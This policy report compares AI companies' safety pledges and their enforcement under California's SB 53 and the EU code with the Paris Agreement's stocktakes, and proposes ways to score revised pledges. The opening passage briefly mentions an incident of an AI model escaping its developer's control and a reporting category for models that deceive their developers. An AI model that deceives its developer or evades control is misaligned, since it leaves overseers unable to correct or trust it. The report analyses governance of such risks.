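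SB 53 might not have required OpenAI to report the attack to California. The Institute for Law & AI points out that three of the law's four categories of reportable incident require physical harm, or damage of at least $1 billion. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer, but only if this shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. A state executive order now requires officials to recommend changes to the definition of a reportable incident so that it covers losses of control like this one.

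### Complaints that companies broke their own frameworks

SB 53 faced an early test in February 2026, when the Midas Project, the watchdog group behind the Seoul Tracker, claimed that OpenAI had violated it. OpenAI had rated its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex as "high" risk for cybersecurity. The company's safety framework called for special safeguards against misaligned behaviour at that level, and the watchdog said OpenAI had released the model without them. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reported OpenAI's reply that the safeguards were necessary only if a model could also work independently for long periods. OpenAI called its own wording "ambiguous" and acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure such independence.

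The attorney general's office would not confirm or deny an investigation, and no penalty has become public. The framework's ambiguity is a weak defence for OpenAI, which wrote it and could have clarified it before releasing the model. But the ambiguity could make a case hard to win, since a court would have to decide what the framework required before deciding whether OpenAI had complied.

The watchdog's September complaint, which concerns missing risk assessments, depends less on interpretation. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May, sets out risk tiers for cyberattacks, weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control. OpenAI then released a preview of GPT-5.6, the full GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra without publishing a tier for any of them, Forlini reported. At $1 million per violation, three violations would cost at most $3 million. OpenAI said it was confident that it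 had complied, and it had assessed the models under its older Preparedness Framework. That framework has no category for loss of control, so those assessments don't fully answer the complaint. No penalty has been made public in this case either.

A precise promise makes a breach easier to see. In August 2025, xAI promised not to deploy any model that lied more than half the time on a test called MASK. A week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which lied 71.9 per cent of the time. *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, by Gallagher for The Midas Project, reports that xAI argued the threshold did not apply to a model designed for coding. SB 53 was not yet in force, so California could not fine the company under it.

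### Whether penalties lead to weaker pledges

If a company can be punished for breaking a clear promise, its lawyers may advise it to make a vague one. Anthropic's documents offer some evidence of this. Just before SB 53 took effect, the company published a separate framework to satisfy the law. Gallagher describes it as much thinner than Anthropic's voluntary policy, with risk tiers but no binding safeguards. OpenAI also has two documents and says its voluntary one includes practices that "go beyond current legal requirements".

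In February 2026, Anthropic dropped the promise to pause development from its voluntary policy. Legal penalties are a less likely explanation for this change. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, said it had created enormous pressure to declare that the company's models lacked dangerous capabilities. Pausing while competitors kept building would have been very expensive, whether or not anyone could fine Anthropic for refusing.

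Meta signed the Seoul commitments, which nobody could enforce, but refused to sign the EU code. According to ITPro, the company objected to "legal uncertainties" and to measures that it said went well beyond the AI Act. Meta avoided the code's specific commitments by not signing, but it still has to meet its duties under the Act.

Climate policy provides an older example. Under the Kyoto Protocol, the predecessor of the Paris Agreement, a country that missed its emissions target had to make up the shortfall in the next period, plus 30 per cent. Canada was far above its target and announced in December 2011 that it would withdraw. Its environment minister put the cost of complying at 14 billion Canadian dollars. The penalty did not make Canada comply, and the Paris Agreement instead set up a committee that cannot impose penalties.

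The European Commission says most of the relevant developers have signed the EU code and are carrying it out. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* names Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI among them. They accepted a text much more specific than the Seoul commitments, knowing that the Commission could start issuing fines within about a year. Signing also made it easier to show that they complied with a law they could not avoid.

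OpenAI's case suggests that legal duties can also lead companies to make new promises. Its May framework covers loss of control, which its voluntary framework does not, and the May framework's four categories match the four risks in the EU code. The law very probably caused this addition, since OpenAI wrote the document to explain how it meets legal requirements. The change may have been only on paper, since the company then published no tiers.

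Political scientists had a similar argument about treaties in the 1990s. Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes argued in 1993 that governments usually break agreements because the text is unclear or they lack the capacity to comply, so help and clarification work better than punishment. George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom replied in 1996 that compliance looks good mainly because governments sign agreements that require little of them, and that more demanding agreements need enforcement. AI companies have the money and staff to comply, so the case for relying on help is weaker for them than for poor countries. They can also clarify their own frameworks, which are often unclear.

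Dean Ball, a policy analyst whom Gallagher quotes, sees it as a strength that SB 53 does not prescribe what frameworks must contain, because the technology changes too fast for legislators to choose the best standards. Gallagher replies that companies left to write their own rules will settle on the weakest ones. A law could partly address both concerns by listing the risks and decisions that every framework must cover while leaving the technical tests to specialists. Companies could not then escape a penalty by leaving a subject out.

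Customers can also punish a company for refusing to drop a restriction. In March 2026 the US Defense Department excluded Anthropic from its supply chain after the company refused to let the department use Claude for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. A federal appeals court upheld the exclusion under one law, and Anthropic has asked for a rehearing. The Institute for Law & AI recounts that, in a separate case, a judge found that the government had retaliated against the company for its criticism. Anthropic's restrictions were not summit pledges, but other companies may conclude that they could lose a large customer by setting a firm public limit.

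SB 53's fine is probably too small to explain much of what companies write or do. Suppose a new model would raise the revenue of a company earning $20 billion a year by 5 per cent. Each week of delay would cost the company about $19 million, or 19 times the maximum fine for one violation. A 10 per cent chance of the largest EU fine would have an expected cost of $60 million, or about three weeks of delay. Companies that keep their legal documents vague may worry more about lawsuits in which a court can order them to change how they build and test models.

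## Collective stocktakes and the revision of pledges

Under the Paris Agreement, governments assess every five years what all their climate plans achieve together. Two years later, each government submits a new plan (NDC) that should take the findings into account. AI summit pledges have no such timetable, and several companies have rewritten their safety promises to make them weaker.

### How the Paris cycle works

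The global stocktake, an assessment held every five years, has three stages. The UN first collects information, including governments' reports and scientific studies. Experts and government delegates then discuss it in a technical assessment. For the first stocktake, this ran from June 2022 to June 2023 and led to a report with 17 main findings. Finally, governments negotiate a decision at the annual climate conference, as they did in Dubai in December 2023.

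Governments have to agree on the stocktake's political decision by consensus, so one that dislikes a technical finding can try to keep it out. In *Lessons from GST1 and latest NDCs*, Pérez Català, Brandemann and colleagues (2026) list the failure of technical findings to systematically reach the political decision as one of the first stocktake's main limitations.

The Dubai decision acknowledged that the world was not on track to limit warming to 1.5°C. It called on governments to help triple the world's renewable energy capacity by 2030, double the rate at which energy efficiency improves, and move away from fossil fuels. But it did not divide these goals among countries. Experts in Brazil told Pérez Català and colleagues that their country could not triple its renewable share, since fossil fuels supply only 12 per cent of its electricity. Nigerian experts described their country's policies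 as a contribution to the global target, not a promise to triple its own capacity. Both readings are reasonable, and under either one nobody could accuse the country of missing the target.

Each government must explain in its new NDC how the stocktake informed it, and each NDC should go further than the last. Under the treaty, a new NDC "will represent a progression", which is less clearly binding than "shall" would have been. A government may also change its NDC at any time "with a view to enhancing its level of ambition", which discourages weaker targets without plainly forbidding them. No committee decides whether a new plan is stronger than the old one.

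It can be hard to judge whether a revised pledge is stronger than the one it replaces. Nigeria used to promise cuts below a forecast of its future emissions. It now promises to emit 32.2 per cent less in 2035 than in 2018, according to the IEA's *The new round of NDCs does not imply stronger annual emissions reductions*. The new target is much easier to check, but comparing it with the old one depends on the forecast.

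### The plans due in 2025

Governments had to submit their new NDCs by 10 February 2025, the same day AI companies' safety frameworks were due. About 13 of the 195 parties, or 7 per cent, met the deadline. The AI companies did better, as twelve of the twenty eventual Seoul signatories had published a framework by about that date, but a company can approve a document faster than a government can agree on an economic plan.

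| Date | Parties that had submitted a new NDC |
|---|---|
| 10 February 2025 (deadline) | About 13 |
| 30 September 2025 | 64 |
| 9 November 2025 | 113 |
| 31 December 2025 | 128 |
| 31 August 2026 | 154 |
| 9 November 2026 | 163 |

The autumn 2025 figures come from a UNFCCC message to governments, and the year-end figure from the UN Development Programme (UNDP). UNDP also found that 53 parties submitted in November 2025, as that year's climate conference approached. The conference seems to have been a more effective deadline than the official one. The latest figure comes from a draft decision from the November 2026 conference in Antalya (UNFCCC, 2026). Governments failed to adopt the draft.

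The UN Environment Programme (UNEP) estimates every year how much warming governments' climate plans would allow. Its October 2026 report projects 2.6°C by 2100 if governments carry out their latest pledges in full, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *World falling ‘dangerously short’ on climate action*. Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026) explains that the pledges would cut emissions by 11 to 15 per cent between 2025 and 2035. Bringing warming back to 1.5°C by 2100 after a temporary overshoot would require a 45 per cent cut, so governments have promised between a quarter and a third of the necessary reduction.

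The new plans have hardly changed the outlook. UNEP's *Emissions Gap Report 2025* (2025) projected warming of 2.3 to 2.5°C if the plans were fully implemented, down from 2.6 to 2.8°C a year earlier. But 0.1°C of that improvement came from changes in method, and UNEP expected the American withdrawal from the Paris Agreement to cancel another 0.1°C. The 2026 figure is 2.6°C, the bottom of the 2024 range. Climate Action Tracker's *Warming Projections Global Update* (2026) also projects 2.6°C if governments meet their 2030 and 2035 targets, unchanged from before.

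A second UN report, which counts only the pledges in the official registry, gives a lower figure. *World's climate pledges would cut emissions a tenth of what's needed*, in Hürriyet Daily News, reports an estimated cut of 6 per cent by 2035, well below the previous year's estimate because the United States has left.

### What the new plans say about the stocktake

Beuermann, Brandemann and colleagues (2026), in *GST in NDCs*, found that 92 per cent of the 75 new national climate plans they studied mentioned the stocktake, and 71 per cent drew on at least one of its specific calls to cut emissions. Governments had submitted these plans by the end of January 2026, and the plans covered about 81 per cent of global emissions. The researchers used an AI tool to find relevant passages and then checked its results by hand.

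The study separates plans that credit the stocktake for a policy from plans that only cover the same subject. For example, 96 per cent of plans covered forests and other ecosystems, but only 41 per cent credited the stocktake on that subject. For seven of the Dubai calls, the table gives the share of plans that credited the stocktake and the verb that introduced the call.

| Call in the Dubai decision | Verb | Plans crediting the stocktake |
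|---|---|---|
| Triple renewable capacity and double efficiency gains | Calls on | 60% |
| Move away from fossil fuels | Calls on | 43% |
| Protect forests and other ecosystems | Emphasises | 41% |
| Cut methane and other gases besides carbon dioxide | Calls on | 40% |
| Phase down coal power | Calls on | 27% |
| Phase out inefficient fossil fuel subsidies | Calls on | 19% |
| Strengthen 2030 targets | Requests | 9% |

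These figures give little support to Pérez Català and colleagues' expectation that governments would respond more to calls with stronger verbs. The call to strengthen 2030 targets drew the least response even though it used "requests", one of the stronger verbs, while the much weaker "emphasises" drew more response than several stronger verbs. Governments' willingness to do what was asked probably mattered more than the wording.

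Even a plan that credits the stocktake may contain nothing new. One of the study's examples is the EU's target of getting 42.5 per cent of its energy from renewables by 2030, which the EU had put into law in October 2023, two months before the stocktake ended. Another is Colombia's target of 600,000 electric vehicles by 2030, which was already in its 2020 NDC. Beuermann and colleagues leave open whether the stocktake made governments more ambitious or only changed how they described existing plans.

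Other reviews reached similar conclusions. C2ES's *NDCs 3.0*, which covers plans submitted by August 2025, found that some governments used the stocktake as a framework while others barely mentioned it. The Wuppertal Institute's *Following Up on the First Global Stocktake* (2026) describes a study of 113 plans, which used the stocktake mainly as a general frame of reference.

Interviews and questionnaires can show influence that the plans don't mention. Pérez Català and colleagues asked climate-policy researchers in nine countries what the stocktake had changed. The clearest effects were in India and Nigeria. India's government explicitly considered the stocktake when it approved its 2035 targets, and Nigeria added firmer commitments on methane and on ending gas flaring by 2030. Experts in Mexico and Argentina saw little or no effect, and Argentina later expanded its oil and gas production.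 These are the informed opinions of a small group, but the experts had no obvious reason to report failure where the stocktake had succeeded.

### Cheaper technology as an explanation

Governments responded most to the call on renewables, where costs had also fallen furthest. Solar power became about 90 per cent cheaper between 2010 and 2023, before the first stocktake ended. *Strengthening climate multilateralism for a new era of delivery* (Stiell, 2026) reports that more than 90 per cent of new renewable projects now generate electricity more cheaply than fossil fuels. A government that wanted cheap electricity would have planned more solar farms even without the call made in Dubai.

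The cost of clean technology explains much less about whether governments phase out coal or fuel subsidies, since closing a mine or raising petrol prices hurts particular voters whatever solar panels cost. The stocktake's calls for these phase-outs are therefore a better test of its influence, and governments largely ignored them. Pérez Català and colleagues also found more effect on the adoption of clean technology than on the phase-out of fossil fuels.

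The renewables call may also have been popular because it contained a number and a date, which make a target easier to copy into a national plan. Beuermann and colleagues recommend more calls of this kind for the second stocktake, which will end in 2028. Methane is a partial exception to the cost explanation, because 15 plans that credited the stocktake set targets for methane or other gases. But more than 150 countries had already joined a separate methane pledge, launched in 2021.

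The IEA found that the round of plans after the stocktake was no tougher than the round before, which suggests that the stocktake did not strongly affect ambition. Under the previous round, from around the time of the 2021 Glasgow conference, energy-related carbon dioxide emissions would have fallen by about 1 per cent a year until 2030. Under the new one, they would rise by 0.4 per cent a year from 2024 to 2035, or fall by 0.3 per cent a year if countries kept every conditional promise. The American withdrawal makes the new round look weaker, so the comparison can't rule out a small positive effect elsewhere.

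Some of the new plans are better in other ways. UNFCCC's *2025 NDC Synthesis Report* (2025) found that 89 per cent of the first 64 parties to submit new plans had targets for their whole economy, up from 81 per cent in their previous plans, a difference of about five countries. The stocktake had encouraged such targets, but many governments were already moving towards them.

Simon Stiell, the UN's climate chief, argues that without UN cooperation the world would be heading for well over 4°C of warming instead of about 2.6°C. Cooperation probably did lower the figure, partly by creating demand for clean technology. But his comparison also counts the effects of national subsidies and industrial policies that began before the Paris Agreement. The 2023 stocktake came too late to explain most of the progress.

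### The closest thing AI has to a stocktake

Governments commissioned the International AI Safety Report at Bletchley Park in 2023. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs it, and full editions appeared in January 2025 and February 2026. Both editions review what AI systems can do, what risks they pose and how well safeguards work, but neither adds up governments' or companies' pledges. The 2026 edition counts twelve companies that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, but it doesn't estimate how much those frameworks reduce risk.

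The UN's scientific panel on AI, which Bengio co-chairs with the journalist Maria Ressa, presented its first report in Geneva in July 2026. It has 40 members and covers seven subjects, from the economy to child safety. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) says the panel found that AI systems' capacity for software tasks was doubling every four to seven months, while reliable ways to control them lagged behind. The panel made no policy recommendations because its co-chairs feared that doing so would politicise its evidence.

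Both reports serve as the technical stage of a stocktake by identifying gaps in how developers measure and reduce risks before releasing a system. This gives governments a reason to ask for stronger pledges, but no government has to respond, and neither report estimates how much risk would remain if every company kept its pledges. The UN panel plans a separate brief on how well different governance instruments work, which could come closer to a full stocktake, especially if it appears before the second UN dialogue on AI in May 2027 and the Geneva summit a month later.

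Measuring the remaining gap would be harder for AI than for climate. A tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage wherever it comes from, so one country's extra cuts can make up for another's shortfall. Safety promises don't offset one another in this way. If nine companies stop their models from helping with biological weapons and a tenth does not, the tenth company's model may be enough for an attacker, and an average across companies would hide this problem.

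A stocktake of AI pledges could instead list the main risks and record whether each leading developer, including those that never signed anything, has promised to control each one. The Future of Life Institute's index already has much of the necessary information at the level of whole frameworks. A summit could ask DeepSeek and Alibaba, which never promised a framework, to pledge one, and ask Mistral and Z.ai to keep their pledges. The host could also borrow the Paris rule and ask every signatory to explain how it used the latest scientific findings, or why it did not.

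### Promises to pause

The Seoul text, unlike the Paris Agreement, has no rule against weaker pledges. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had "weakened or voided" promises to pause on their own if their models approached a danger threshold. Some of the companies had made their promises depend on what competitors do, which reviewers called a "moving goalpost".

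The companies' own frameworks support the finding for at least three of the four.

| Company | Earlier promise | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | September 2023: pause training if safeguards fall behind a model's abilities | February 2026: no general promise to pause alone, though it may delay if it has a significant lead over rivals |
| OpenAI | December 2023: stop developing a model whose risk stays above "high" after safeguards | April 2025: may relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards |
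| Google DeepMind | May 2024: put a model on hold, or take extra precautions, if it reaches a warning level before safeguards are ready | February 2025: following the framework may depend on whether other developers adopt similar measures |

Anthropic made the clearest change. The third version of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The strongest safeguards are now partly in the second group, so the company is promising less restraint than before, though the new version also adds disclosure through regular risk reports.

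OpenAI kept more of its original promise. Before relaxing a requirement, it has to confirm that the risks have changed, announce the decision, and keep its safeguards stronger than a rival's. The first version of Google DeepMind's pledge let the company take extra precautions instead of pausing, so it was never a strict promise to pause.

Meta's case is less clear. In its first framework, from February 2025, Meta promised to stop developing a model that would "uniquely" enable a catastrophe if it could not reduce the risk. The word "uniquely" already made the promise depend on what other models could do. The institute's summary doesn't explain what Meta loosened later. In it, the institute urges Anthropic and Google DeepMind, but not Meta or OpenAI, to reverse their changes on pausing.

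### Why companies loosened them

Anthropic's main reason is that its rivals have not bound themselves. It argues that if careful developers stop while others continue, the least careful ones will set the pace, and the careful ones will lose their ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. Google DeepMind similarly argues that one company's precautions do much less good when others don't take them.

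This is a reasonable argument for any one company, and an honest condition is better than a promise the company doesn't intend to keep. But if every leading developer waits for the others, none of the promises will take effect. The companies already knew in 2023 and 2024 that they had competitors, but their models had since come closer to the thresholds, so they might lose more by pausing.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind's chief executive have all since expressed support for the option of a joint slowdown or pause. According to the Future of Life Institute, it would take effect only if well-resourced companies in several countries, including the United States and China, stopped at the same time under terms that others could verify. The proposals don't define what would trigger a pause, what would end it or who would decide, so a tracker can't yet test them as pledges.

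Climate pledges have held up better than this when a major party left. Most governments submitted new nationally determined contributions (NDCs) even though the United States was leaving the Paris Agreement, and together they had far more reason to worry about competitors than a single small state would. But many of the new NDCs required little beyond governments' existing policies, whereas a company that stopped training its best model could lose customers within weeks.

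Anthropic published its change and its reasons, as the Seoul commitments require. However, the Seoul promise not to develop or deploy a model with intolerable risks has no exception for competition, and a signatory can't remove that promise by editing its own framework. A signatory could still argue that its model adds no intolerable risk if rivals have released equally dangerous ones, and this is hard to refute because the Seoul text is vague.

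### The White House commitments after 2024

The commitments that AI companies made to the Biden administration have an uncertain status because that administration left office in January 2025. Nobody rewrote them, and by their own terms they last until regulation covers the same issues, so the change of president did not end them. President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on his first day in office, but the order was separate from the commitments.

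Between the election and the inauguration, a reporter asked all 16 signatories whether they would keep their commitments. FedScoop's *Where Biden’s voluntary AI commitments go from here* reports that only Inflection AI and Scale AI clearly said they would, and that Nvidia said its position had not changed. Anthropic and Microsoft declined to comment. OpenAI, Amazon, IBM and Salesforce made general statements that did not answer the question, and the article gives no reply from the other seven.

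Anthropic caused further confusion in March 2025 when it removed a reference to the commitments from its website. After press reports, it said it still stood by them. Without that statement, a tracker could easily have recorded a withdrawal the company had not intended.

Parts of the commitments continued in other forms. Tanner and colleagues note that a US government centre agreed with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026 to evaluate their models before release, adding to earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. This extended part of the policy to xAI, which had never publicly signed the White House commitments. Nicol Turner Lee of Brookings had predicted in FedScoop that companies would face less federal pressure. She may have been right about subjects such as bias, but the government later asked for more access for national security.

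The change of administration also makes it possible to test whether the pledge had any effect. Wang and colleagues scored the companies on what they had published by the end of 2024, three weeks before Biden left office. Researchers could apply the same 30 indicators again. A fall in disclosure on subjects that no new law covers would suggest that the White House's attention had mattered, though fiercer competition could also make companies more secretive. If disclosure stayed the same, the companies may have had their own reasons for publishing.

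Until a signatory withdraws or a law replaces the text, trackers should treat these commitments as open but unsupported. They could ask each company once a year whether it still accepts them and record a missing reply as "no response". Climate analysts had to make a similar choice about the American NDC. Climate Action Tracker removed the NDC from its projections in 2025, before the withdrawal took legal effect, while Beuermann and colleagues kept it because the withdrawal came at the end of their study period. Both choices were defensible because the analysts disclosed them.

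### Scoring a promise that has changed

Suppose a company promised in 2024 to pause if a model reached a threshold, then revised the promise in 2026 to apply only if its rivals paused too. If a model then reaches the threshold and the company and its rivals all continue, the company has kept its current promise but broken its original one. A tracker that uses only the current text would rate the company fully compliant, so any company could improve its score by promising less.

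Judging a company only against the original text of its pledge causes different problems. A company might replace an outdated test with a better one and then lose marks for not running the old test. It might also promise more than before and fail to deliver the extra part, and the tracker would miss that failure.

| What the company did | Original text | Current text |
|---|---|---|
| Loosened a promise and met only the looser version | Broken | Kept |
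| Loosened a promise whose conditions have not yet arisen | Not triggered | Not triggered |
| Strengthened a promise and met only the older version | Kept | Broken |
| Replaced a test with a stricter one and ran it | Kept in substance | Kept |

Trackers should publish results against both the original and the current text of a company's pledges. A company that made ten promises, later loosened two, and met all ten in their current form but only eight in their original form would score 100 per cent against the current text and 80 per cent against the original. Averaging the two to 90 per cent would hide the change. For the Seoul commitments, the result against the original text should come first, because the signatories made that promise to governments and have not jointly amended it. The current framework is more useful for predicting what a company will do next, and California's law requires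 the company to follow that version.

UNEP's 2026 report is a good example of this practice. UNEP used to measure the gap between pledges and a path that would limit warming to 1.5°C with little or no overshoot. That path is no longer possible, so the new report uses one that allows a temporary overshoot. According to the summary reposted in Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026), the 2035 gap is 16 billion tonnes by the new measure and would have been 25 billion by the old one. Readers can see that the smaller number comes from a change in the target, not from better pledges.

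The date of a revision also matters. A company that loosens a threshold before any of its models comes close may have learned something about the threshold, but a company that does so just after a model has crossed it needs a much better explanation. METR found that Anthropic's models might already have crossed an early warning threshold, so a tracker should test them against both the old and the new wording.

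Trackers need a dated copy of every framework from the day a company signs, since companies can replace the version on their websites. California's law helps by requiring large developers to publish major changes, with their reasons, within 30 days. A tracker can then record whether the company changed its promise because of new evidence, a new law or competition, and let readers decide which reasons they accept.

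Pledges that require nothing new need a separate rule. When a government's climate target would allow higher emissions than its current policies will produce, Climate Action Tracker uses the lower figure in its projections, so the government gets neither penalty nor credit for the easy target. An AI tracker could do the same when a company replaces a demanding pledge with a description of what it already does.
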